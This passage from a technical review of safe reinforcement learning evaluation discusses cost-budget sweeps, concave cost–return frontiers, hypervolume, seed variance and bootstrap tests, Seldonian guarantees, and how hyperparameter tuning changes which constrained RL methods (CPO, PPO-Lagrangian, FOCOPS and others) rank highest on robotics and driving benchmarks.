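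Some of these changes rest on small differences. On PointCircle1 with a budget of 10, the three average returns were 43.4, 42.4 and 41.3, with standard deviations between 3 and 5, so their order could be due to chance. With a budget of 25, PPO-PID beat the fixed multiplier by only 46.1 to 45.2. The fixed multiplier's cost was also 4.75, well below the budget, because its value came from a smoothed curve that predicted the cost badly. The result for PPO-PID on PointGoal1 is clearer, because its average cost was 27.5, with a standard deviation of 2.1, well over the budget of 10.

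No method passed on PointGoal1 with a budget of 25, but the fixed multiplier and PPO-Lagrangian were only about 2% over, with average costs of 25.48 and 25.52. With a budget of 26, both would have passed, and the fixed multiplier would have won with a return of 23.8.

Spoor and colleagues chose their recommended budgets, none of which is 25, from both steep and flat parts of each frontier, to test methods where caution lowers returns a lot and where it lowers them only a little. On PointButton1, no method's return exceeded 5.6 at either tested budget. Looser budgets allow much higher returns, so the recommended budgets of 50 and 150 should separate the methods better. The recommended budgets are useful for comparing algorithms, but they don't all make sense as safety requirements. For example, a budget of 400 allows a robot to break the speed limit in 40% of the steps in a 1,000-step episode.

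### Can a frontier become steeper again?

Hopper's curve conflicts with a basic property of constrained problems. If V(d) is the highest expected return any policy can achieve with an expected cost of at most d, then the slope of V never increases as d increases.

To see why, suppose policy A has a cost of 10 and a return of 20, and policy B has a cost of 50 and a return of 40. Choosing between them by coin toss before each episode gives an expected cost of 30 and an expected return of 30, so the true frontier must have a return of at least 30 at a cost of 30. If an experiment found a policy with a cost of 30 and a return of only 24, the measured curve would have a slope of 0.2 from A to that policy and 0.8 from there to B. The coin toss would give a higher return at the same cost, so that policy couldn't be on the true frontier.

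The same argument works for any two policies and any mixing probability μ:

V(μd₁ + (1 − μ)d₂) ≥ μV(d₁) + (1 − μ)V(d₂).

V is concave because the achievable pairs of cost and return form a convex set, meaning that every point on the line segment between two achievable pairs is also achievable.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) show in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the coin toss is unnecessary. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. Expected discounted return and cost are weighted sums of these frequencies. For any mixture of two policies, there is a single policy with the same frequencies, and therefore the same return and cost. This policy randomises its actions within an episode, so there is no need to pick one of the two policies at the start. Paternain and colleagues also prove that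 a sufficiently flexible neural network can come arbitrarily close to the best policy.

The achievable pairs can still form a convex set when policies are deterministic. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) uses an earlier result that this holds if the agent has zero probability of landing on any one exact state. The variation in the state then replaces the randomness in the policy.

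Spoor and colleagues interpret the steep section of Hopper's curve above 300 as a region where the constraint becomes restrictive again. The true frontier can't have this shape, so the steep section must come from how they trained the policies or estimated the curve.

The researchers' Hopper results allow a rough check. PPO-Lagrangian trained for a budget of 25 had a cost of 24.5 and a return of 1,683. Policies trained with the fixed multiplier chosen for a budget of 400 had a cost of 428.9 and a return of 1,980. Using the fixed-multiplier policies in 80% of episodes and the PPO-Lagrangian policies in the rest would give an average cost of about 347 and an average return of about 1,920. PPO-PID had the same cost, 347, but a return of only 1,713.

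The mixture therefore beats PPO-PID by 206. However, the fixed multiplier's return had a standard deviation of 623 over ten seeds, so the standard error of that difference is about 165. The apparent dip in the middle of the frontier could easily be noise.

On Hopper and PointPush1, Spoor and colleagues also found small regions where return fell as the allowed cost rose, and they suggest that smoothing over highly variable seeds caused this. Return can't fall this way on a true frontier either, because any policy that meets a strict budget also meets a looser one. The right-hand end of Hopper's curve is probably the least certain part, because the multiplier they used for a budget of 400 was 0.07, below the lowest value in their sweep.

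Training could produce a real dip in the measured curve if PPO found worse policies at intermediate costs than at either end. In theory, the best policy for a fixed multiplier w maximises J_r − wJ_c and always lies on the true frontier, at a point where the slope is w. But Spoor and colleagues rescaled the updates so that, at a multiplier of 1, return and cost have equal influence whatever their units. The actual weight on cost is therefore λβ, where β is the size of the reward gradient divided by the size of the cost gradient. Because β changes during training, the weight changes even when λ is fixed, and the final policy need not be the best one for any single weight.

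One correction is to draw the lowest concave curve that lies on or above all the measured points, which shows what mixing the policies could achieve. This curve tends to be too high when the measurements are noisy, because it passes through the luckiest results. Retesting the policies behind those results on new episodes would correct for the luck.

The correction also assumes that average cost is the right measure of safety. The Hopper mixture has an average cost of 347, but most of its episodes use policies that average 429. If every episode must stay within a cost of 400, mixing doesn't help.

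### Sweeps with other methods

Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian on CRAX with budgets of 15, 25 and 35. Its cost followed the budget, and reducing the budget from 25 to 15 lost substantially more return than raising it to 35 gained. A concave frontier predicts this, because V(25) must be at least the average of V(15) and V(35). The sweep covered only one method, so it doesn't show whether the CRAX rankings would change with the budget. Its range was also narrow for some tasks. On Level 1 of Humanoid Velocity, the largest budget is only 3% of PPO's cost.

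Results from other sweeps can reflect failures in training. *OmniPiano* (2026) trained simulated robot hands to play the piano with limits on motor power, using budgets of 4.32, 14.4, 43.2 and 144. With CPO, the two looser budgets gave more accurate playing than the two stricter ones. With another constrained method, CUP, the loosest budget gave the least accurate playing. Loosening the budget can't lower the best achievable accuracy, so either CUP failed to find the best policy the budget allowed or the result was chance, as there were only three seeds. Neither method met the budget of 4.32 by the end of training.

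Researchers can also vary the weight on cost instead of the budget. *HASARD* (2025), a set of tasks in a first-person video game, tried fixed penalties of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2 per unit of cost. The results ranged widely, and reducing cost always meant giving up reward. *SB-TRPO* varied a setting that controls how strongly its method favours safety, which produced a roughly straight frontier. Most of the baselines fell below it, but the paper trained each baseline only with a budget of 0. A sweep for every method would make the comparison fairer.

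An empirical frontier depends on the training method as well as the task. Spoor and colleagues repeated their PointCircle1 sweep with SAC instead of PPO, using 15 multipliers and five seeds, and got a less favourable tradeoff. The type of policy matters too. In *Safe Score Matching* (2026), a policy that used a diffusion model to choose actions earned more reward at lower cost than a standard policy trained under the same kind of constraint. A budget that looks restrictive for one method may therefore reduce another method's return very little.

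### Summarising a frontier in one number

Hypervolume measures how much of the space of possible results a frontier dominates. With only return and cost, it is an area. The researcher picks a reference point, with a high cost and a low return, and measures the area between that point and the frontier. If the policies are in order of increasing cost and return, and the reference return is zero, then

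hypervolume = sum over i of R_i × (C_{i+1} − C_i),

where R_i and C_i are the return and cost of policy i, and the last C is the reference cost.

Suppose two methods each produce one policy with a cost of 20 and another with a cost of 60. Method X's policies earn returns of 10 and 40, respectively, and method Y's earn 22 and 24. With a reference cost of 100, X has a hypervolume of 10 × 40 + 40 × 40, or 2,000, and Y has a hypervolume of 22 × 40 + 24 × 40, or 1,840.

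| Reference cost | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,000 | 1,840 |
| 70 | 800 | 1,120 |

Moving the reference cost to 70 puts Y ahead, even though the policies haven't changed. *PRISM* (2026), a paper on learning with several rewards, follows the common practice of placing the reference point at or slightly beyond the worst values on the frontier. It warns that hypervolume is hard to interpret because it has no direct connection to how useful a policy is.

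With one return and one cost, dividing the hypervolume by the reference cost gives the best return available at each budget, averaged over all budgets from zero to the reference cost. Budgets that no policy meets count as zero. Method X's average is 20 for budgets up to 100, but 11.4 for budgets up to 70. The reference cost should therefore be the loosest budget that anyone would accept.

Some researchers divide hypervolume by the largest area possible. *Explainable physics-based constraints on reinforcement learning for accelerator controls* (2025) does this for a particle accelerator, where the two goals are less heat and fewer equipment trips. It uses an ideal point as well as a reference point and reports the dominated share of the rectangle between them. This percentage is easier to read, but it depends on the choice of both points. Publishing the individual costs and returns alongside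 it would let readers recalculate it for the budgets they care about.

### Several budgets from recorded data

In their offline learning benchmark, Liu and colleagues trained each method under several budgets, but not all later offline studies do this. Keswani and colleagues, for example, used one budget per suite. Their results can still show how much the choice of budget matters, because multiplying each normalised cost by the budget gives the original cost, which can then be compared with other budgets.

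FOCAL stayed within the cost budget of 5 on all nine MetaDrive driving tasks, while the older method LSPC did so on three. Ranking feasible policies first puts FOCAL ahead on six tasks and LSPC ahead on three. However, LSPC's average cost never exceeded 9.1, so all of its policies would have passed with a budget of 10. LSPC would then have ranked ahead of FOCAL on eight of the nine tasks because it earned more reward. This calculation uses the policies as trained, and retraining for a budget of 10 might change them.

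Some offline methods take a target cost as an input, so researchers can test one trained policy at many budgets. The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) works this way, but its actual cost can be far from the target. In Keswani and colleagues' tests, CDT's average cost on the CarGoal2 task was six times the budget. A sweep with such a method should therefore plot the measured cost rather than the target cost.

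*Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) also conditions its policy on a budget. Its main results give one normalised cost per task, such as 0.79 with a standard deviation of 2.10 on PointButton1. Separate results for each budget would show which budgets the policy met.

### What a sweep costs

Spoor and colleagues trained 2,480 policies, which took about 57,000 core-hours, or 148 days on a 16-core computer. Most of that time went into tracing the frontiers, which took 2,000 runs. Comparing three methods at one budget, on eight tasks with ten seeds each, took only 240. Adding a second budget to an experiment therefore takes much less computation than tracing a whole frontier, and it was enough to reveal the changes of winner in their table.

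Faster simulators make it practical to test more cost budgets. The main CRAX experiments took two weeks on one graphics processor, and Tomilin and colleagues estimate that the same experiments would take close to a year on Safety-Gymnasium. Two of the eight methods, PPO and PPO with a fixed penalty, don't use the budget. Retraining the other six for each additional budget would therefore take roughly a week and a half on CRAX, or about nine months on Safety-Gymnasium.

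Researchers usually train an unconstrained agent anyway, and they can use its cost to choose which budgets to test, because it shows which budgets would bind. Training the other methods at one budget just below that cost and another far below it would cover both mild and severe restrictions. For requirements on average cost, mixing a method's two policies also gives an achievable return at any budget in between, with no further training.

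## How many training runs does a comparison need?

Training the same method twice with the same configuration can produce very different policies. Tetteh and Fleming trained PPO-Lagrangian ten times on the hardest of their three MetaDrive driving settings and tested each policy on the same 50 episodes. One policy had a catastrophe, meaning a cost above four times the budget, in 14% of its episodes, while another had a catastrophe in 60% of them.

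A method's average result is therefore uncertain for two reasons. Each policy has good and bad episodes, and longer testing averages these out. Training also produces good and bad policies, and only more training runs average those out. With S training runs and n test episodes per policy,

(standard error)² = V_policies / S + V_episodes / (S × n),

where V_policies is the variance between the policies' true results and V_episodes is the variance between episodes of one policy. Increasing n shrinks only the second term.

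### Fifty episodes from each of ten seeds

The ten PPO-Lagrangian policies had 158 catastrophes in 500 episodes, or 31.6%. Each policy ran 50 of these episodes, and a policy that crashes in one episode is more likely than average to crash in another, so the episodes are not independent tests of the method. The ten policies' rates have a standard deviation of 12.9 percentage points, so the standard error of their average is 12.9/√10, or 4.1 points. About 130 independent tests would give the same precision. Treating all 500 episodes as independent would give a standard error of √(0.316 × 0.684 / 500), or 2.1 points.

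Training more policies would help more than testing each one for longer. With 50 episodes, each policy's measured rate has an error of about 6 points, which implies that the true rates have a standard deviation of about 11 points. Testing the ten policies on unlimited episodes would reduce the standard error only from 4.1 to 3.5 points. Training ten more policies and testing each on 50 episodes would reduce it to 2.9.

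A bootstrap over seeds takes this grouping into account. Tetteh and Fleming used one to compare PPO-Lagrangian with their own method:

1. Draw ten policies at random from a method's ten, allowing repeats, and keep each policy's 50 episodes together.
2. Average the catastrophe rates of the policies drawn.
3. Do the same for the other method and subtract one average from the other.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

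The new method's catastrophe rate was 19.4%, a reduction of 12.2 points, with an interval of −21.8 to −3.2 points for the change. Treating all the episodes as independent would give an interval of about −17.6 to −6.8, a little over half as wide. The wider interval accounts only for variation between training runs. Every policy drove the same 50 scenarios, and the bootstrap did not resample them, so a different set of roads could change the result further.

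With very few seeds, a bootstrap interval is usually too narrow. On the easiest driving setting, Tetteh and Fleming trained three policies with each method. PPO-Lagrangian's catastrophe rates were 20%, 12% and 10%, and the new method's were 28%, 50% and 20%. The bootstrap interval for the increase runs from 5.3 to 35.3 points, which excludes zero. A permutation test gives weaker evidence. There are 20 ways to divide the six rates into two groups of three, and two of them produce an increase as large as the observed one, so the one-sided p-value is 0.10. The lowest possible p-value with three runs per method is 0.05.

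### The MetaDrive result and its replication

With only three seeds, the comparison on the hardest setting could have favored either method, depending on the seeds. The new method's catastrophe rate was 18.7 points lower than PPO-Lagrangian's on the first three seeds, but 5.3 points higher on seeds 789, 2718 and 3141.

Tetteh and Fleming also did a second set of runs to test a different calibration of the new method, but the calibration never took effect in MetaDrive, so the runs repeated the original configuration. On the hardest setting, the five new policies had a catastrophe rate of 27.6%, 8.2 percentage points above the rate for the original ten and only 4 points below PPO-Lagrangian's. On the other two settings, the original and repeated runs differed by 7.5 and 6.8 points.

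The repeat doesn't contradict the original finding, because a reduction of 4 points is within the interval of −21.8 to −3.2. A permutation test on the two sets gives a p-value of 0.29, so chance could easily explain the gap between them. Pooling all 15 runs gives a catastrophe rate of 22.1%, which is 9.5 points below PPO-Lagrangian's. Tetteh and Fleming conclude that the direction of the change is detectable but the estimate of its size is imprecise.

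Even the direction of the effect is less certain than the interval alone suggests, because Tetteh and Fleming compared the methods in four environments. The catastrophe rate rose on the easiest driving setting and barely changed on the medium one (from 26.0% to 28.0%) or in a Bullet-Safety-Gym task (from 13.2% to 12.7%). If a method had no effect anywhere, at least one of four independent 95% intervals would still exclude zero about 19% of the time. They report all four results, so readers can allow for this.

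### How many runs are enough?

The problem has been well known since 2017, when Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained a simulated runner ten times, changing only the random seed (*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*). They split the runs into two groups of five and compared the groups' average learning curves. A t-test gave a p-value of 0.0016, although both groups used the same algorithm and settings. There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, and some will produce groups that differ a lot by chance, so this result shows that a misleading comparison is possible but not how common it is. At the time, some papers averaged fewer than five runs or reported only their best ones.

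Henderson and colleagues suggest a power analysis rather than a fixed number of runs. A power analysis estimates how often an experiment would detect a real improvement of a given size. Their version multiplies a method's results by 1.25 and uses resampling to check how often a significance test detects the difference. If the test rarely detects it, the experiment needs more runs.

A standard approximation gives the number directly. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the 5% significance level, each method needs about

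16 × s² / Δ² runs,

where s is the standard deviation between runs. In the MetaDrive comparison, s was about 11 points across the two methods. Detecting a true reduction of 12.2 points would take about 14 runs per method, and detecting one of 6 points would take about 56.

Tomilin and colleagues measured how precision improves with more seeds in CRAX. They trained all eight methods 20 times on the easiest level of all eight tasks, for a total of 1,280 runs. They calculated the half-width of the 95% confidence interval for the final result as a percentage of the mean. This half-width, averaged over tasks, methods, and both return and cost, fell from about 90% with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five. Using more than five seeds helped much less on most tasks, and the researchers chose ten for their main results.

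The number of training runs needed depends heavily on the task. With 10 seeds, the half-width was about 5% on the goal-reaching and circling tasks but about 30% on the box-pushing, leg-lifting and walking tasks. On the hardest tasks, it stayed near 30% even with 20 seeds because training occasionally failed to produce a useful policy.

A small sample can also look precise because it misses occasional failures. On the box-pushing task and one with a robotic arm, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to give similar results. If one run in ten fails, the chance of seeing no failures is 73% with three runs, 35% with ten and 12% with 20. A researcher can't tell from a narrow interval whether three similar runs missed such failures.

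A percentage of the mean also doesn't show whether a method satisfies its constraint, which depends on how far the cost is from the budget. On the CRAX goal task, PPO-Lagrangian passed with a mean cost of 24.9 and FOCOPS failed with 25.1. If the 5% half-width for this task applies to cost, each mean is uncertain by about 1.25, and ten seeds are far too few to show that the two methods are on different sides of the budget.

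### Should extreme runs count?

In 2021, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues argued in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that papers should report intervals instead of single averages. They also proposed summarising results with the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. One exceptional score can dominate an ordinary mean, especially with few runs, but has little effect on the interquartile mean.

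Trimming extreme runs helps when comparing how well algorithms typically learn, but in safety research the exceptional run may be the dangerous one. Yun and colleagues summarize their lane-keeping and drone results with and without trimming, which shows its effect. The table gives the share of safe episodes for two methods, each with ten seeds.

| Method and task | All episodes | Interquartile mean over seeds |
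|---|---|---|
| CPO, drone | 70.0% | 83.3% |
| CPO, lane | 64.2% | 73.7% |
| SAC-Lagrangian, drone | 58.6% | 64.3% |
| SAC-Lagrangian, lane | 30.0% | 16.7% |

Trimming makes CPO look safer on both tasks and SAC-Lagrangian look less safe in the lane task. The first row would result if seven CPO policies were safe in every episode and three in none. Dropping the two best and two worst would leave five safe policies and one unsafe, or 83.3%. The last row fits the opposite case, with three safe policies and seven unsafe ones. When runs either succeed or fail completely, the interquartile mean overstates the share of the more common outcome.

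Whether trimming is acceptable depends on what happens to a bad policy. A company that trains ten policies, tests them thoroughly and deploys one can discard the failures, so it may care mostly about typical runs. If a company instead trains a separate policy on each customer's robot, it will deploy the failures too, so its summary should include the harm they cause.

In the MetaDrive comparison, dropping the two highest and two lowest catastrophe rates for each method makes little difference. The rates are then 29.3% for PPO-Lagrangian and 19.0% for the new method, so the reduction does not come only from a few extreme runs.

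### The share of feasible runs

An ordinary mean over all training runs can hide an extreme one. Suppose the cost budget is 25 and five runs produce policies with mean costs of 10, 12, 14, 15 and 70. Their average is 24.2, so the method passes, although one policy's mean cost is nearly three times the budget. Dropping the highest and lowest runs excludes that policy entirely and lowers the average to 13.7.

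A 95% t-interval for the mean runs from about −8 to 56. The interval contains the budget, so the result is inconclusive. Costs can't be negative, so the lower end also shows that a normal distribution fits these costs badly. It is more informative to report that four of the five runs were feasible and that the fifth had a cost of 70.

The constraint applies to each policy separately, and one of the five violates it. The average would matter if the five policies were deployed in one fleet and their harm added up.

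*Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in its results for O3SRL, a method that learns from recorded data and adjusts the weight on cost by repeatedly choosing from a small set of values. In the DroneRun task, a simulated drone earns reward for flying fast but must stay within safety limits. O3SRL's normalised cost on this task was 0.68 ± 1.18, and the results table marks it as safe because 0.68 is below the limit of 1.

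The ± figure is the standard deviation over three seeds. Costs cannot be negative, and the three normalised costs must add up to 3 × 0.68, or 2.04. They are most spread out when one run accounts for the whole total. The sample standard deviation of 0, 0 and 2.04 is

√[(0.68² + 0.68² + 1.36²) / 2] = 1.18,

which is exactly the published figure. One of the three policies therefore had about twice the permitted cost, and the other two had almost none. (Dividing by 3 instead of 2 would give a standard deviation of at most 0.96, so the published figure must be the sample version.)

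The same table marks an older method, CPQ, as unsafe on the BallCircle task, where its normalised cost was 1.11 ± 1.92. This also fits only one pattern, with two runs at almost no cost and one at about 3.3 times the limit. Both methods had two feasible runs out of three, but only CPQ is marked unsafe because its worst run had a higher cost.

Counting feasible runs still supports O3SRL's overall result. On each of the other seven tasks in the table, the normalised costs of its three runs add up to less than 1, so no single run can have exceeded the limit. Across all eight tasks, 23 of 24 runs were feasible, each judged on 20 test episodes. This count is stronger evidence than eight averages below 1 because it shows how consistently training produced a feasible policy.

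In the MetaDrive comparison, none of the 20 policies on the hardest setting had a mean cost within the budget of 25, so the new method never satisfied the constraint there, although it may have made catastrophes rarer. Across all three settings, only one of the 36 policies had a mean cost within the budget, and it was trained with PPO-Lagrangian.

Papers should therefore report the share of feasible runs, the number of runs, and the cost of the worst run. With few runs, the estimated share is very uncertain. Four feasible runs out of five give a 95% interval of about 28% to 99% for the true share. Even ten feasible runs out of ten are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%, by the same reasoning as the 3/n rule for test episodes.

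The share also counts a policy just over the budget as a complete failure, so only half of a method's policies might count as feasible even if all their costs are between 24 and 26. The worst run's cost distinguishes this case from one in which half the policies are dangerous. A designer who needs every policy to be feasible can train with a slightly lower budget to leave a margin.

### Limiting the chance of an unsafe policy

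The share of feasible runs estimates the probability that training returns a feasible policy. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues made that kind of probability the safety requirement itself in *Preventing Undesirable Behavior of Intelligent Machines* (2019). They call algorithms that meet such a requirement Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. For a cost constraint, the requirement is

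Pr(J_c(a(D)) ≤ d) ≥ 1 − δ,

where D is the training data, a is the training algorithm, and a(D) is the policy it returns. With δ = 0.05, the algorithm may return an unsafe policy at most 5% of the time. The ordinary constraint limits the average cost of one policy over many episodes, whereas this one limits how often training itself goes wrong.

A typical Seldonian algorithm uses part of its data to find a candidate policy and keeps the rest for a safety test. The test calculates an upper confidence bound on the candidate's cost. If the bound is at most the budget d, the algorithm returns the policy. Otherwise, it returns "No Solution Found", which counts as safe. In a simulator, a researcher could run the same test on each trained policy using fresh episodes, and accept the policy only if the upper bound is at most d.

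In the five-run example, an accurate test would very probably reject the policy with a cost of 70, however good the other four were. It might also reject the policy with a cost of 15 if there were too few test episodes to bring the upper bound below 25.

An algorithm that never returns a policy meets the requirement, just as a robot that never moves can satisfy a cost budget. Researchers therefore need to report how often the algorithm returns a policy and how much reward those policies earn.

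The guarantee also limits the share of all training attempts that return an unsafe policy, including attempts that return no policy. Suppose that 90 of 100 candidates are unsafe and the test wrongly accepts 5% of them, or 4.5 on average. If it also accepts half of the ten safe candidates, the algorithm returns 9.5 policies on average, and 47% of those are unsafe. It still meets the 5% requirement because only 4.5% of attempts return an unsafe policy. Someone deploying a returned policy would want to know the 47% figure, which depends on how often training produces safe candidates.

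Each retraining after a rejection gives an unsafe policy another chance to pass. If all the candidates were unsafe and each had a 5% chance of passing, the probability of accepting at least one in 20 attempts would be 64%. Dividing δ by the number of attempts planned in advance keeps the overall risk below 5% but makes each test stricter.

Without such a test, a researcher could estimate the failure rate by counting unsafe policies over many training runs. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5% would take 59 runs with no failures. At the training speed Tomilin and colleagues report for PPO on the robotic-arm task, 59 runs would take about 13 hours on one graphics processor. PPO-Lagrangian averages 4.7 hours per run on the hardest MetaDrive setting, so 59 runs would take more than 11 days.

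## How far do tuning and software decide the ranking?

In 2017, Achiam and colleagues reported that CPO enforced constraints better than a Lagrangian method. In 2019, Ray and colleagues found the opposite in Safety Gym, where CPO exceeded the cost budget in almost every environment and two Lagrangian methods came close to meeting it. Achiam was a lead author on both papers, so loyalty to one method probably doesn't explain the difference. The tasks, settings and code all changed, and any of these changes could have reversed the order.

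### Why CPO's result reversed

Ray and colleagues blame approximation errors in CPO and infer that the Safety Gym tasks are harder than those in earlier tests of the method.

CPO's guarantee applies to an idealised update. Achiam and colleagues first derive an update that provably keeps every new policy within the budget, but its steps are too small to be practical. They replace it with a trust region, which allows larger steps but also some violation:

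J_c(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) × γε / (1 − γ)²

Here J_c is the discounted cost, δ limits how far the policy may move in one update, and ε measures how much the new policy's choice of actions changes expected future cost in the worst state. The software solves this second update only approximately, to keep the computation manageable for a neural network.

With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the bound allows an excess of 1,400 × ε. Halving that excess requires cutting δ to a quarter of its value, which shortens the steps again. CPO's worst-case safety therefore depends on δ, which the researcher tunes.

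Lagrangian methods also use approximate estimates of future cost, but the multiplier keeps rising as long as the measured cost exceeds the budget, whatever the reason. CPO calculates its weight on cost from scratch at each update. If it consistently underestimates how much an update will raise the cost, it can repeat the mistake every time. This could explain why the Lagrangian methods coped better, but the 2019 experiments don't separate this effect from other possible causes.

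The evidence that difficulty caused the reversal is mixed. CPO's violations were worst with Doggo, the hardest robot to control. However, CPO's excess cost as a fraction of unconstrained PPO's was smaller on the level with more hazards (0.428) than on the easier level (0.757). That fraction could fall even if CPO's excess grew, because PPO incurs more cost on the harder level.

Ray and colleagues' 2019 version of CPO also left out the trained failure predictor that the original used to adjust the cost signal. If the predictor made the agent more cautious, removing it would have increased violations. Ray and colleagues tuned every algorithm by hand, ran three seeds, and warned readers not to treat the results as the best each type of algorithm could achieve.

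To separate these causes, researchers would have to run both versions of CPO on both sets of tasks, with equal tuning for the Lagrangian methods. If the original version also failed in Safety Gym, the missing predictor couldn't be the main cause.

Later results don't settle whether CPO meets cost budgets better than Lagrangian methods do. Tetteh and Fleming trained CPO and PPO-Lagrangian on the Safety-Gymnasium racing track, using OmniSafe, a shared library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms. On the two levels with barriers, CPO's average training cost was about 36, while PPO-Lagrangian's was 68 on one level and 56 on the other. Only two of six runs with each method were within the budget of 25. Yun and colleagues also found more safe episodes with CPO than with SAC-Lagrangian, but in Ramanujam and colleagues' tests, TRPO-Lagrangian met the budget slightly more often than CPO. When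 Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) set the budget to zero on a pole-balancing task in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian all failed to meet it.

### Ordinary learning settings

Tomilin and colleagues tested how much an agent's general learning settings, which have nothing to do with safety, matter. They varied one setting at a time for four methods on three CRAX tasks, with three seeds for each value.

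Cost hardly changed. On the goal-reaching and box-pushing tasks, PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID and FOCOPS exceeded the budget of 25 by more than 1.5 in only one configuration, where PPO-PID responded weakly to the current excess and had a cost of 28.3. The third task, which uses a robotic arm, had a few larger violations. P3O was less reliable on that task, with a cost of 32.2 at its standard settings and 49.8 at a lower learning rate.

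Return changed much more. One of the most important settings was PPO's clip range. A clip range of 0.3 removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than 30% of its old value in an update. The table gives returns after 300 million steps, with only one column for FOCOPS because it has no clip range.

| Task | PPO-Lagrangian, clip 0.3 | PPO-Lagrangian, clip 0.1 | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|
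| Point Goal | 33.9 | 37.2 | 36.8 |
| Point Push | 25.3 | 81.2 | 50.3 |
| Reacher Reach | 38.0 | 108.7 | 112.9 |

On Point Push, the smaller clip range raised PPO-Lagrangian's return from half of FOCOPS's to well above FOCOPS's, with a cost of 24.9. The returns of PPO-PID and P3O rose to 81.4 and 82.1, but their costs of 25.1 and 25.9 narrowly fail a strict test of the cost limit.

In the main CRAX ranking, which used a clip range of 0.3, FOCOPS won Level 1 of Point Push with a return of 64.3 after 500 million steps. With a smaller clip range, PPO-Lagrangian earned more in 300 million steps than the best FOCOPS setting in the sweep, which reached 71.2 after 500 million. FOCOPS's win on this task therefore seems to depend on a poor setting for its competitors.

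Giving every method the same settings doesn't make a comparison fair either. The entropy coefficient encourages exploration by rewarding an agent for keeping its actions random. Raising it from 0.005 to 0.02 on Point Push increased PPO-Lagrangian's return from 25.3 to 70.1 but reduced FOCOPS's from 50.3 to 29.3. This reversed the ranking, taking FOCOPS from about twice PPO-Lagrangian's return to less than half of it.

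The sweep varied one setting at a time, so it covered only 11 of the 243 possible combinations of five settings with three values each. It therefore can't show whether a smaller clip range and a higher entropy coefficient would help more together. Three seeds may also be too few. The next table compares results for the standard settings on the robotic-arm task in the sweep and in the main experiments, both after 500 million steps.

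| Method | Return, sweep (3 seeds) | Return, main results (10 seeds) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 56.8 | 100.2 |
| PPO-PID | 67.9 | 89.4 |
| P3O | 31.4 | 98.6 |
| FOCOPS | 120.7 | 149.4 |
| PPO-Sauté | 24.8 | 176.6 |

All five differences are in the same direction, so something besides the choice of seeds may have differed between the two sets of runs. The gaps are as large as many of the effects in the sweep. For example, changing P3O's starting penalty raised its return on this task from 31.4 to 76.5, but its return at the standard setting was 98.6 in the main results. PPO-Lagrangian's improvement from 38.0 to 108.7 with a smaller clip range is doubtful for the same reason. The Point Push result is more reliable, because PPO-Lagrangian's return at the standard settings was between 25 and 32 in all three sets of runs.

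### Does the multiplier's learning rate matter?

Tomilin and colleagues tried learning rates of 3, 10 and 30 for PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier. On Point Goal, return stayed between 34.1 and 34.5 and cost between 24.5 and 25.0. These small differences appear to conflict with earlier work. Zhang and colleagues found that raising the rate could reduce performance dramatically, and advised keeping it far below the policy's learning rate. In their experiments it was 30 times lower. Stooke and colleagues also found large effects in 2020. Faster updates reduced violations during training but eventually reduced return as well.

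The results differ partly because the studies measured different things. Stooke and colleagues added up violations over all of training, while the CRAX sweep reports only results from the end. A multiplier that swings widely at first can settle later, and 500 million steps give it plenty of time.

The size of the budget may matter too. Zhang and colleagues wanted policies with no violations, so they limited discounted cost to 0.1. Under the basic update rule, an agent with a discounted cost of 5 raises λ by 4.9 times the learning rate, but an agent with zero cost lowers it by only 0.1 times the rate, so it takes 49 zero-cost updates to undo one such increase. With a budget of 25, costs of 0 and 50 move λ equally far in opposite directions. A high learning rate is therefore more likely to leave the agent too cautious when the budget is close to zero.

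Zhang and colleagues also used algorithms that learn from stored experience and update the multiplier λ using a neural network's estimate of future cost. With a cost limit of 0.1, an estimation error of 0.2 can make λ increase when it should decrease, but the same error would hardly matter with a limit of 25.

Even within CRAX, the same learning rate has different effects on different tasks. The update uses cost per step, so on a task with T steps per episode, a rate of 3 is equivalent to a rate of 3/T on episodic cost. That is 0.0015 for box-pushing (2,000 steps) and 0.015 for the robotic arm (200 steps). The arm task at the highest setting, 30, had the highest equivalent rate, 0.15. It was also the only one of the nine combinations of task and rate where cost clearly exceeded the budget, at 28.3, and its return was lower than at the other two rates. With three seeds this is only suggestive,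 but the result is consistent with the earlier warnings about high rates.

The CRAX result supports only the claim that long training with a budget of 25 usually ended near that budget across a tenfold range of rates. It doesn't show that the rate is unimportant for shorter training, stricter budgets or safety while learning.

### How unequal tuning favours a new method

Researchers usually try many settings for their own method and run older methods with default or published settings. Suppose two methods are equally good, and the return from a randomly chosen setting is normally distributed with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The expected best return is 50 for a method given one trial and about 69 for a method given 20, a gap due entirely to tuning.

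When retrained, the tuned agent will keep its advantage only to the extent that some settings are really better. If results vary only because of the seeds, new runs of the chosen setting will average 50. Retraining with new seeds removes the luck but still leaves the older method untuned.

Tetteh and Fleming give an example of how much the baseline matters. On the hardest level of the racing track, their method exceeded four times the budget in 8.0% of test episodes. They compared it with two versions of PPO-Lagrangian. One used 40 update iterations on each batch of experience, the same as their method, and the other used 10 and a slightly different starting Lagrange multiplier.

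| PPO-Lagrangian baseline | Policies | Baseline's catastrophe rate | Apparent effect of the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 update iterations | 2 | 2.5% | 5.5 points worse |
| 10 update iterations | 3 | 18.3% | 10.3 points better |

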